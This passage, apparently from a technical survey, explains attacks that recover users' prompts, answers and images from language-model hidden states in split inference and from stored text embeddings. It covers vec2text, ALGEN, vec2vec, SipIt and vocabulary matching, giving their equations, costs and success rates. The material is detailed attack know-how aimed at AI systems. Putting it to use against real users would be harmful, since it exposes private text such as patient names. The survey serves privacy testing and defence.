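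Gu and colleagues tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on financial, medical and general questions, with the first four and last four layers on the user's side. BLEU scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) were between 0.84 and 0.996 for recovered prompts and between 0.66 and 0.98 for recovered answers. The F1 for named entities was 77% on medical text from the smallest model, compared with 8% for random text, and 84% on financial text from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with less than 1% for random text.

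The attack needed both learning and search to do this well. The inversion model trained on 50 texts scored a BLEU between 0.56 and 0.92 on prompts, and a plain search with no initial guess scored below 0.04 in seven of the nine tests. But when the search started from a rough guess, it could correct most of the remaining errors. Gu and colleagues also found that fewer surrogate texts made the initial guess worse but barely changed the final result, as long as the attacker had a few. A shortage of surrogate data is therefore much less of an obstacle to an attacker with even an approximate copy of the weights.

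### Recovering images as well as text

Some language models also accept images. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, a small network converts these to the language model's width, and the language model processes them like tokens placed before the text. In split inference, the server therefore receives hidden states for both the image and the text.

Jin and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, each split between user and server about two thirds of the way through its language model. Their attack, RASR, trains separate networks for text and images. A single-layer transformer predicts the text token at each position, and a chain of networks maps the language model's vectors back to the vision encoder's and then to pixels. RASR then uses the weights of the user's part of the model to refine both results. It adjusts the image so that its states match the ones the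 server received, and it re-evaluates any token that the text network predicted with less than 85% confidence.

The text network alone recovered 96.2% of tokens on average, and 73% of texts in full. Refinement raised these figures to 99.5% and 96%. The network needs only pairs of states and texts, so its results are also relevant to an attacker without weights. The conditions were favourable, because the network was trained on at least 20,000 texts from the same dataset as each test. Each test used only 120 texts.

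The images were less exact. For photographs of faces, the typical pixel error was about 12% of the full brightness range, and the mean squared error was less than half that of the best earlier method. The examples keep the layout, colours and general appearance of the originals. Refinement brought the hidden states more than 50% closer to the target but hardly sharpened any edges. Jin and colleagues suggest that many images with slightly different details produce nearly the same states. Text is less affected by this problem because an attacker only has to choose among a fixed set of tokens.

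A blurred reconstruction of a face can still reveal private facts. A classifier that looked for ten attributes, such as glasses, a beard or a smile, was right 87% of the time on the faces recovered from Qwen and 89% on those from LLaVA, compared with 94% on the original photographs. But several of the attributes are rare, so always guessing the more common answer would be right about 80% of the time on the full dataset. In a fairer test, where guessing scores 50%, Jin and colleagues read the attributes directly from the hidden states with linear classifiers and got 77% to 83%, depending on the layer.

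### How much protection depth gives

The attacks of Luo and colleagues and the newer ones all recover more from early layers than from later ones, as do Hotmap and Cunningham's small test. But the protection a user gains from later layers varies greatly with the attack.

Jin and colleagues recovered 100% of tokens after the first layer of both their models, and 91% from Qwen and 97% from LLaVA after the last layer. Luo and colleagues ran an attack with no text and one query per token, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 13% over the layers of Llama 3.2. Their classifier trained on mismatched text lost only 11 points on the same model, though on a different test set, so the deeper states evidently still contain most of the tokens. Luo and colleagues found that the clusters spread out and overlap in later layers, so an attacker needs more examples to learn the boundaries between them.

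PIDI gives the strongest evidence that keeping more layers on the user's side protects the text. As the user kept three, four, five and then six layers at each end of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, BLEU on prompts fell from 0.95 to 0.84, 0.73 and 0.62. It probably fell this steeply because the attacker had only the original versions of these layers, so each extra fine-tuned layer added to the error. But with six layers at each end, BLEU on the answers was still 0.83, and the user had to run 12 of the model's 28 layers, which is a lot of computation for someone who split the model to avoid running it.

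### Choices in designing a test

The single-layer transformer of Jin and colleagues is a sensible default for testing a system with a learned attack on hidden states. It predicts one token per position, so it can't drop sentences, and it can use the preceding states as context. It did far better than the much larger Embed Parrot, although the two studies used different models and data. A classifier like Luo and colleagues' is simpler and worth running as a baseline. An encoder-decoder could be more useful when a defence removes or reorders positions, because it doesn't rely on each state matching one token.

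In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues recovered prompts from a target model's written answers by using the model itself as the decoder. They trained only an encoder, fed its output into the unchanged target model, and matched earlier methods with 80% less training data. The same approach might reduce the data needed to invert hidden states, but it requires the target model's weights.

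Surrogate data should first cover the vocabulary. Random sequences can supply tokens that the attacker's texts lack, as long as the system accepts nonsense as input. The tester should then add text of the kind the service handles, because an attacker can usually guess whether a service is for doctors or programmers. A second run with unrelated text would show how much the result depends on that guess. The amount of data needed varies by system, since 50 texts were plenty for PIDI while 9,485 were too few for T5 to learn code. It is safer to keep adding data until the score stops rising.

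The tester also has to decide which layers to attack. These studies report results for one layer at a time, and none tests a single inversion model across all layers. For each outside party, it is often enough to attack the earliest layer whose states that party receives. If the cut changes randomly, the tester needs one inversion model per layer, but at the prices Luo and colleagues used, collecting matching data for all 32 layers of Phi-3.5 would cost less than $200.

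## Recovering text from a single embedding vector

A text embedding is harder to invert than a list of hidden states, because an attacker can't confirm the first word before guessing the second. If a guess has one wrong word, its vector will differ slightly from the target, but the attacker can't tell from the difference which word it is.

Pooling averages a text's hidden states, and many different sets of hidden states have the same average. This doesn't prove that exact inversion is impossible, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length and their averages may all be different. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, argue that it does, while Tragoudaras and colleagues more cautiously call the task "non-trivial". An embedding can also hold far more information than a short text contains. GTR-base, an open embedding model that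 many of these studies attack, produces 768 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 32 bits each, while a text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs at most 480 bits. For short texts, the main difficulty is therefore finding the text that produced the vector.

### Decoding the vector in one pass

Li and colleagues' own attack, GEIA, trains a GPT-2 model to write the sentence directly. The embedding $v$ takes the place of the first token's input vector, and training minimises

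$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid v, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

On short chat messages, Li and colleagues' GEIA attack reached an F1 of 53% to 63% across five embedding models, compared with 36% to 41% for a network that predicts only an unordered set of words. On Wikipedia sentences, which are longer and contain far more names, GEIA's F1 was 34% to 37%.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) tested the same kind of decoder on 32-token Wikipedia passages. The decoder had an F1 of 47% but a BLEU of 1.0, so it recovered many of the words but hardly any of the phrases.

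### How vec2text corrects its own drafts

GEIA never checks its answer, although anyone who can request embeddings could embed the guess and compare it with the target. Morris and colleagues built vec2text around this check. It looks for the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the target:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos\big(\phi(x), v\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding model. Nobody can try every text, so vec2text uses two trained networks, both based on T5-base, to make good guesses.

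The first network is the inverter, which writes an initial draft. T5 expects a sequence of vectors as input, so a small network expands the target into 16 of them:

$$P(v) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 v)$$

where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. These 16 vectors are called pseudo-tokens, because they go where word vectors normally would but don't stand for particular words. For GTR-base, the expansion turns 768 numbers into 12,288.

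The attacker then embeds the draft, which gives a second vector $\hat{v}$. The second network, the corrector, receives

$$\big[\,P_1(v),\; P_2(\hat{v}),\; P_3(v - \hat{v}),\; w_1, \dots, w_n\,\big]$$

The first three parts of the corrector's input are the target vector, the draft's vector and the difference between them. A separate small network expands each of these into 16 pseudo-tokens. The rest is the input embeddings of the draft's $n$ tokens. The corrector writes a new draft from this input, the attacker embeds it, and the cycle repeats.

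Morris and colleagues ran the inverter on texts they already had, embedded its drafts and trained the corrector to produce the originals. The training covered only single corrections, but the corrector can be run repeatedly.

The example is a Wikipedia sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass. The name is correct in every draft, so the table shows only the other details.

| Text | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity to target |
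|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | – |
| Inverter's draft | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| After one correction | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| After two corrections | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| After three corrections | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

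In the first round, the corrector compares the target with the vector of the draft about an artist born in 1974. It fixes the year and fills in the description, which raises the similarity from 0.85 to 0.99. In the second round, it starts from the improved draft, whose vector is much closer to the target, and fixes the day and the town. The third round only adds a comma.

The draft with a similarity of 0.99 still had the wrong birthday and birthplace, so a draft can be very close to the target vector and still get some of the most identifying details wrong. If the similarity is exactly 1, the attacker can tell that the text is right, unless another text has the same vector, and Morris and colleagues found no evidence of such collisions. The T5 attack on hidden states gives the attacker no comparable way to tell whether it has succeeded.

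The strongest version of vec2text keeps $b$ drafts at once. In each round, the corrector proposes $b$ rewrites of each draft, and the attacker embeds all $b^2$ rewrites and keeps the $b$ whose embeddings are closest to the target. With $b = 8$, the widest search that Morris and colleagues tried, 50 rounds take up to 3,200 requests to the embedding model.

### The 92% result of 2023

Vec2text is best known for recovering 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from their GTR-base embeddings. Morris and colleagues had trained it on five million passages of the same kind and length, and they ran 50 rounds of correction with the wider search. Without the wider search, 50 rounds recovered 40.6% exactly. None of the inverter's first drafts matched exactly.

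The attack was less successful on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, where it recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens. Seputis and colleagues reran the best GTR-base setting with the released weights and got 94.0%. Their result confirms the main reported figure for those weights, but does not show that a newly trained copy would do as well.

Two experiments suggest that the text really comes from the vector and not from fluent guessing. In the first, Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that never received the draft's vector. It recovered 4.2% of passages after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector. In the second, they replaced the inverter's draft with random tokens. After 20 rounds, vec2text still recovered 50.0% of passages, compared with 51.6% from the proper draft. (Elsewhere the paper gives 40.2% for what appears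 to be the same 20-round setting, so its scores without the wider search are less certain than the 92%.)

Morris and colleagues also attacked 32-token extracts from hospital notes in which made-up names replaced the real ones. Although their inversion model was trained on Wikipedia, it recovered the patient's full name in 89% of the extracts. It recovered the entire text of only 26%, so the exact-match rate greatly understates how often an attacker would learn a patient's name.

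### Newer commercial embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained an inverter and a corrector for each model on 8.8 million web passages. They tried to recover 800 texts in each of five categories from their embeddings, each text 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

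| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts are prompts from a public collection that contain words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not patient records. Many may follow familiar patterns, which would make them easier to reconstruct. When a language model reworded the general instructions, recovery fell by three to six percentage points on every embedding model, which also suggests that familiar wording is easier to recover.

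Training the networks for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, or roughly 308 GPU-hours, and training all three sets took about 773 GPU-hours. Once trained, the networks needed about four seconds per text on one card. An attacker with a large stolen database would spread the training time over many texts.

Elaasar and Lopes' test lacked a no-vector control, which matters less for exact matches than for BERTScore. A network with no information would rarely guess a whole 60-character text. The health prompts were also the same for every embedding model, so if guessing common prompts worked well, it should have worked on GTR-base too, where the total was only 14.8%. On BERTScore, all the prose scored above 87, but unrelated English sentences can score about 83.

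The ranking of the three models is less certain. The selected inverter for text-embedding-3-small was trained for 136,772 updates, compared with 45,592 for mistral-embed and 34,194 for GTR-base. Inverters with more training updates also had higher exact-match scores, so the differences may partly reflect how Elaasar and Lopes trained the attacks. This table is therefore not a sound basis for choosing an embedding model for privacy.

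The results on GTR-base might look like a failed replication, since 9.0% of Wikipedia passages is a long way from 92%. But almost everything about the two tests differed:

- Elaasar and Lopes trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, while Morris and colleagues trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages like those in the test.
- Their test texts were much shorter than the longest training passages, a mismatch that also lowered vec2text's scores for Seputis and colleagues.
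- They allowed at most five corrections and kept only one draft at a time, while the 92% came from 50 rounds with the wider search.

The newer figures measure how much text a search using fairly little compute can recover from current commercial embeddings. More rounds and a wider search raised recovery considerably in 2023, and would probably do so here.

### Aligning two embedding spaces with a few pairs

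Vec2text needs millions of pairs of texts and vectors for every embedding model it attacks. These are inexpensive to produce with access to the embedding service. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million passages at $35 at 2023 prices. But an attacker who can't use the service may have only a few leaked pairs.

In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) reduce the number of text-vector pairs needed by separating two jobs that vec2text's inverter does together. They first train a decoder to turn a small open model's vectors into text, using 150,000 public texts and nothing from the victim. This took three hours on one graphics card. They then find a matrix that converts the victim's vectors into the open model's vectors, so that the same decoder can turn them into text.

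Suppose the attacker has $b$ texts with the victim's vectors for them. Put those vectors in the rows of a matrix $E_V$, and the open model's vectors for the same texts in the rows of $E_A$. The attacker wants the matrix $W$ that minimises the squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{b} \lVert e_A^{(i)} - e_V^{(i)} W \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $E_V^{\top}E_V W = E_V^{\top}E_A$, and therefore

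$$W = (E_V^{\top}E_V)^{-1}E_V^{\top}E_A$$

To read a stolen vector, the attacker multiplies it by $W$ and runs the decoder. No training on the victim's model is necessary.

The inverse in this formula exists only if there are at least as many pairs as numbers in each of the victim's vectors. Text-embedding-ada-002 produces 1,536 numbers, and the main experiments used at most 1,000 pairs. With too few pairs, many matrices fit the data perfectly. The usual choice is the smallest one, $W = E_V^{+}E_A$, where $E_V^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that always exists.

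This matters for the paper's boldest claim, that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack. With one pair $(v, a)$, the smallest solution converts any other vector $u$ into

$$uW = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, a$$

which is always a multiple of $a$. The decoder therefore receives the leaked text's own direction every time, whatever the victim wrote. Only the length of the vector varies, and it shows no more than how similar the victim's text is to the leaked one. The ROUGE-L of about 10 that Chen and colleagues report for one pair is also close to the 7 they got from random vectors. A single pair recovers almost nothing specific to the victim.

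The results are much more convincing with more pairs. ROUGE-L passed 20 with 30 pairs and reached 38 to 46 with 1,000 pairs across six embedding models, including 41 on both OpenAI models tested. Vec2text trained on the same 1,000 pairs stayed below 18. The decoder scored only 54 on the open model's own vectors, so a better decoder would probably improve the attack more than extra pairs would.

Some of the best reconstructions were of standard website text, such as a notice about how TripAdvisor collects guest reviews. Such text may have appeared many times in the decoder's training data. Specific details were harder to recover. In one text about flights from Hermosillo, the attack recovered most of the sentence but replaced the city with Las Vegas. The F1 score for named entities was between 20% and 24%.

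### Inversion without any pairs in advance

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's 2025 attack, from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, needs no pairs and no network trained for the victim's embedding model. The attacker does need to be able to embed new text with that model. The attack has three stages:

1. An ordinary language model starts writing from the prompt "tell me a story". At each step it proposes 30 possible next tokens for each of 30 partial texts. The attacker embeds all 900 candidates and keeps the 30 closest to the target.
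2. The language model writes something similar to the best result, with the same selection by closeness to the target.
3. A correction model combines the attempts so far into one text, which becomes the starting point for another round of the second stage.

The researchers trained the correction model on attempted reconstructions of just 400 documents, all from a single embedding model, and it also worked on the three other embedding models they tried. On 32-token web passages, the complete attack reached an F1 of 50% to 60%. Its reconstructions often keep the facts but rearrange the words. For example, it recovered the 45-foot height and the $450 price from the vector of a passage about tree removal. Adding noise to the vectors had little effect unless the noise was strong enough to ruin search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains its attack on noisy vectors from the start.

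Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov say that their zero-shot attack makes far fewer requests to the embedding model than vec2text does, which is true for an attacker with only a handful of vectors. With their settings, each 32-token round takes about 29,000 requests, so the nine rounds they used on web passages take roughly 260,000 per passage. Vec2text collects its five million pairs of texts and embeddings only once. After about 20 such passages, the zero-shot attack would have made more requests in total, with less accurate results.

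Zero2Text, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines parts of both approaches. As Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) describe it in *Embedding Inference Attack*, a language model proposes sentences and the attacker scores them with the help of a linear map, as in ALGEN. Here the map runs the other way, from the attacker's own embedding space into the victim's. The attacker starts without any pairs and updates the map with each reply from the victim's embedding model, using ridge regression. In its standard form, with the attacker's vectors in $E_A$, this gives

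$$W = (E_A^{\top}E_A + \lambda I)^{-1}E_A^{\top}E_V$$

Adding $\lambda I$, a small positive number along the diagonal, makes the inverse exist even with very few pairs. The attacker can then use the map to judge many candidates locally, which should reduce the number of requests. Zero2Text still requires query access to the victim's embedding model.

### Translating vectors from an unknown model

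Someone who steals a database of embeddings may have neither the original texts nor access to the model that produced the vectors. For this case, Jha and colleagues present vec2vec in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. The method translates the stolen vectors into the embedding space of a model the attacker can use, and it needs no examples of the same text embedded by both models.

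It relies on the idea that different embedding models arrange texts in similar patterns, because they all reflect similarity of meaning. One small network converts the victim's vectors into a shared space, another converts the attacker's vectors into the same space, and two more convert back out. Training combines four goals:

- Translated vectors should be impossible to tell apart from real ones. A separate network tries to tell them apart, and the translator learns to defeat it.
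- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own should return unchanged.
- A vector that goes to the other model's space and back should also return unchanged, so training penalises $\lVert F_2(F_1(x)) - x \rVert^2$, where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two directions of translation.
- Two texts that are similar before translation should be equally similar after it.

Jha and colleagues trained most translators on a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts. They tested each translation by checking whether it was closer to the right vector than to any of 8,191 others. On text of the same kind as the training data, this succeeded 82% to 100% of the time between models of different families. (Three of the models are all based on BERT, and their vectors could already be matched almost perfectly without translation.)

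Hospital notes were much harder. Accuracy was 60% from the Granite model to GTR-base, and 1% from GTR-base to the E5 model. Even 1% is far above chance, but an attacker couldn't rely on it. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs. Picking the best run is harder without the right answers.

A translated vector can be close enough to its true counterpart to identify it among thousands, but too inaccurate to recover the exact text. The translated vectors typically had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 with the true ones. In the Nabo Gass example, the draft at 0.85 had the wrong year, day and town, and the correct birthday and birthplace appeared only above 0.99. Jha and colleagues therefore used translated vectors to infer details such as the topic of an email or a patient's disease, and used zero-shot inversion to recover a rough version of the text.

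| Attack | Text–vector pairs needed in advance | Requests to the victim's model for each text | What the attacker must build for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | About 5 million | Up to 3,200 | An inverter and a corrector |
| ALGEN | 30 to 1,000 for useful results | None | One matrix |
| Zero-shot inversion | None | Roughly 260,000 | Nothing |
| Zero2Text | None | Repeated | One matrix, updated during the attack |
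| Vec2vec | None, but about a million vectors | None | A translator |

### Finding out which model produced the vectors

Most of these attacks require the attacker to know which embedding model the victim uses. A vector's length helps identify the model, since GTR-base produces 768 numbers, mistral-embed 1,024 and text-embedding-3-small 1,536. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an attacker may be able to identify the model without seeing any vectors, by using the victim's search system.

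They assume that the system searches a public collection of documents and that its embedding model is on a known list of candidates. The attacker sends a query and notes which documents come back, then runs the same query on their own copy of the collection with each candidate model. If the two sets of documents are $S_v$ and $S_c$, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|S_v \cap S_c|}{|S_v \cup S_c|}$$

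If the victim's system returns documents A, B and C, and a candidate returns A, B and D, then $J = 2/4$ and the attacker rules that candidate out. The attacker keeps sending queries until one candidate remains.

Odd queries can be especially useful for telling models apart. Raelijohn and colleagues tried random strings of letters, instructions such as "Short answer only" and questions about the system itself. None of these has an obvious matching document, so they reach parts of the embedding space that ordinary questions don't. Some of them still worked after a second model had re-ranked the results, and the method also worked on a real system that passes the retrieved documents to a language model.

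The requirement for identical results could be a weakness in practice. A system that splits its documents differently, or uses approximate search to save time, might return different results from the attacker's copy even with the same embedding model. The attack also doesn't recover text on its own. It helps an attacker prepare to invert vectors obtained some other way, such as from a leaked log of users' queries. In Raelijohn and colleagues' example, those queries come from students who mention a relative's illness while asking for help with homework.

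### Long passages and unfamiliar text

Longer texts are harder for vec2text. On collections outside its training data, Morris and colleagues found that its F1 fell from 98.6% for questions of about 16 tokens to 51.5% for news articles cut to 128 tokens, the longest texts they tested. The vector's limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason, since 128 tokens need fewer than 2,000 bits. A more likely explanation is that each token has less influence on a pooled vector as the text grows. Changing one word in 300 barely moves an average, so the corrector gets less signal from each wrong word.

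Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, tried to reconstruct clinical trial summaries averaging 304 tokens. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction. The released version of vec2text scored 0.70, and further training on such summaries raised this to 0.77. Their method, which fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to read embeddings directly, reached 0.87. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their method read vectors from a different embedding model. A plausible summary of a similar trial could also score well even if its doses and patient numbers were wrong.

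How much text can be recovered depends on its subject as well as its length. Among collections that averaged 91 to 106 tokens, Morris and colleagues' F1 ranged from 64% for financial questions to 79% for Wikipedia passages. ALGEN's ROUGE-L on web search passages was 19 to 29 when its decoder had trained on similar passages, and 15 to 22 when it had trained on a different kind of web text. Its English decoder sometimes turned French text into an English paraphrase. This counts as a failure under word-matching scores, but an English-speaking attacker might prefer it.

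Inversion models can still recover some text unlike their training data. In a test by Seputis and colleagues, the vec2text model for ada-002 recovered 22% of medium-strength passwords and 4% of strong ones, although it had been trained only on web passages. Passwords have no grammar or topic to help the model guess, but they are short.

For a database owner, the length of each stored piece matters, rather than the length of the whole document. When Ondov and colleagues embedded each section of a summary separately, the released vec2text model scored 0.82 with no further training, compared with 0.70 for whole summaries. Companies often split long documents into short passages to make search more precise, which also makes each passage easier to recover.

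## Recovering text from hidden states by search and optimisation

An attacker who has the model's weights can search for a text that produces the hidden states they received, instead of training an inversion model. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, careful searches recovered all or nearly all test prompts exactly. They did so even from deep layers like those where Luo and colleagues' classifier got about one token in five wrong. The hidden states therefore often still contain text that a learned attack fails to recover.

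### Why different prompts produce different states

In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final state. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last layer's hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. With probability one over the random starting weights,

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

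for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A map with this property is called injective. The theorem has four conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly around every point. The smooth activation functions in all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked meet this condition. ReLU, an older function with a sharp corner at zero, doesn't.
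- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two fixed prompts and the squared distance between their states:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots. Finding one set of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off everything except the token and position embeddings separates them. If they differ earlier, making an attention head at the last position attend almost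 entirely to the first difference does so. The set of weights that make this pair collide therefore has no volume. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights that make at least one pair collide also has no volume, and a random draw has zero probability of landing in it.

Training for any finite number of gradient-descent steps has zero probability of moving the weights into that set, so the probability of a collision remains zero. Each step is a real-analytic function of the weights, and it can't turn a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none.

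The theorem extends to the full set of states at any layer. If two prompts had identical states at layer 16, the remaining layers would compute identical final states, which the theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't cover text embeddings that average the states.

The theorem does not fully apply to real models. It covers training by gradient descent on the full dataset or on small batches, but developers usually train large models with AdamW, which rescales each step using past gradients. It also treats weights and states as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Most importantly, it guarantees only that the distance between two states is above zero, and that distance could be too small to measure.

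Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, counting any pair closer than 0.000001 as a collision, and found none in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last layer. The vectors also tend to get longer with depth, which may explain part of the increase. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. The closest pairs they inspected by hand were mostly pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

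In another test, Nikolaou and colleagues added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to the end of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, so that the next word was always "dog". The final states were still clearly different, so they kept some trace of the passages in addition to the prediction of the next token.

### A unique answer can still be hard to find

The theorem shows that a single final state identifies the whole prompt, but it gives no practical way to recover the prompt. Trying every sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take about $10^{90}$ attempts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave a more efficient method for future work.

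An attacker who has only one hidden state still has to rely on training a model to recover text from it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on the hidden state that produces a token in Llama 3.2 1B, whose weights are public. Much like the attacks on text embeddings, it trains a T5 model on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and states instead of searching for the prompt. The attack aims to recover the prompt's meaning.

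Recovery becomes much easier with one state for every position, which is what a split-inference server receives.

### Searching one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues call their search algorithm SipIt. Because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, the attacker can work from left to right, trying vocabulary entries for the next token until one reproduces the observed state.

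Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, with the same embeddings as in the earlier Hotmap example: "Anna" is (2, 0), "has" is (0, 1) and "asthma" is (3, 4). Its single layer adds half the sum of the embeddings of all earlier tokens to each token's embedding. The prompt "Anna has asthma" then produces the states (2, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 4.5). The table shows the state each guess produces, with the match in bold.

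| Known so far | Observed state | Guess "Anna" | Guess "has" | Guess "asthma" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | **(2, 0)** | (0, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Anna | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | **(1, 1)** | (4, 4) |
| Anna has | (4, 4.5) | (3, 0.5) | (1, 1.5) | **(4, 4.5)** |

The attacker needs at most nine trials, instead of the 27 needed to try every possible three-token text. Hotmap would get the second token wrong, because (1, 1) points in almost the same direction as the embedding of "asthma". SipIt avoids this mistake by including the effect of "Anna" in each guess.

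For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary $V$, SipIt needs at most $T \times |V|$ trials. That is about a million for 20 tokens in GPT-2. The algorithm usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It puts an adjustable vector $e$ in the unknown position and moves it to reduce

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(e) - h_t \rVert^2$$

where $F(e)$ is the state that the model would compute with $e$ in that position and $h_t$ is the observed state. After each adjustment, it tests the untried token whose embedding is closest to $e$. The gradient affects only the order of the trials, so a bad gradient slows the search but doesn't cause a wrong answer.

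Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each (90 sentences and 10 sequences of random tokens). It recovered every prompt exactly from the states of one layer of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt, but took about 65 minutes per prompt. A gradient method designed for finding effective prompts recovered none. In another test, SipIt recovered all 150 prompts, each 100 tokens long.

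It also recovered all 50 test prompts, each ten tokens long, from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. The theorem doesn't cover such rounding. The search tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 60 entries for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

These samples are small, and the true failure rate could be as high as 3% even though all 100 attempts in the main test succeeded. But Słowikowski and Majewski reran the released code on 100 web passages of ten tokens and also recovered all of them.

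SipIt finds the right token even when the observed states are inaccurate, as long as the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens. The attacker doesn't know that distance in advance, but can start with a strict tolerance and relax it only if no token matches.

SipIt's main limitation is that it needs the states of all positions at one layer. It can't reconstruct a prompt from the last token's state alone, although Bell (2026) describes it as doing so in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*. If one position's state is missing, the attacker has to guess that token together with the next one, which could take up to about a billion trials with a vocabulary of 32,000.

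### Using a language model to choose what to try first

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), published three months earlier at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a very similar attack, often called vocabulary matching. This attack also extends a known prefix by one token at a time. It differs from SipIt mainly in that the attacker tries the likeliest tokens first, as predicted by a language model, usually the one under attack. Thomas and colleagues report that this reduces the average number of trials per token from half the vocabulary to about 100.

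The same model can give slightly different states for the same text on different hardware, or even between runs on the same graphics card, because the order of additions affects rounding. Thomas and colleagues' attack therefore accepts a candidate token if the sum of the absolute differences between its state and the observed state is below a threshold, which they set for each layer using 50 sample prompts. If no token passes, the attack takes the closest one.

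The published algorithm for this attack stops at the first token below the threshold, and this shortcut causes its few errors. Nikolaou and colleagues incorrectly write that the attack has to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token. On 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, it recovered every prompt from all six tested layers of Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.1 8B, it missed one prompt at layer 21 and three at layer 26. The failures mostly involved unexpected line breaks or hyphens, or accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". Each time, the language model suggested a wrong token that was close enough to pass, so the attack never reached the right one. Thomas and colleagues point out that searching the whole vocabulary would avoid these errors but take longer.

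A password or a random reference number would also be slow to recover this way, because a language model is unlikely to suggest the right characters early. Unusual text is no safer in general, though, because SipIt's gradients don't depend on how predictable the text is. On GPT-2, SipIt took 107 seconds per 100 tokens on random tokens, compared with 129 to 146 seconds on ordinary sentences.

Thomas and colleagues later extended their attack to states that a protocol had shuffled to hide the text.

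### Optimising every position at once

Searching token by token is slow for long prompts. Another method adjusts the input embeddings of all positions together until they produce the observed hidden states, then looks up the corresponding tokens.

Song and Raghunathan's direct search, an early version of this idea, gives every vocabulary entry an adjustable weight at every position, so each position needs about 128,000 weights for Llama 3. Dong and colleagues recovered no tokens correctly when they tried this method on Llama 2's second layer.

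They replaced it with Embedding Recovery, which adjusts the embeddings directly. If $H$ is the matrix of observed states and $F$ is the part of the model that produced it, the attack looks for

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \mathrm{dist}\big(F(W),\, H\big)$$

where $W$ has one row of 4,096 numbers for each token. It then replaces each row with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction. The attacker needs no training text and no information about the subject of the prompt.

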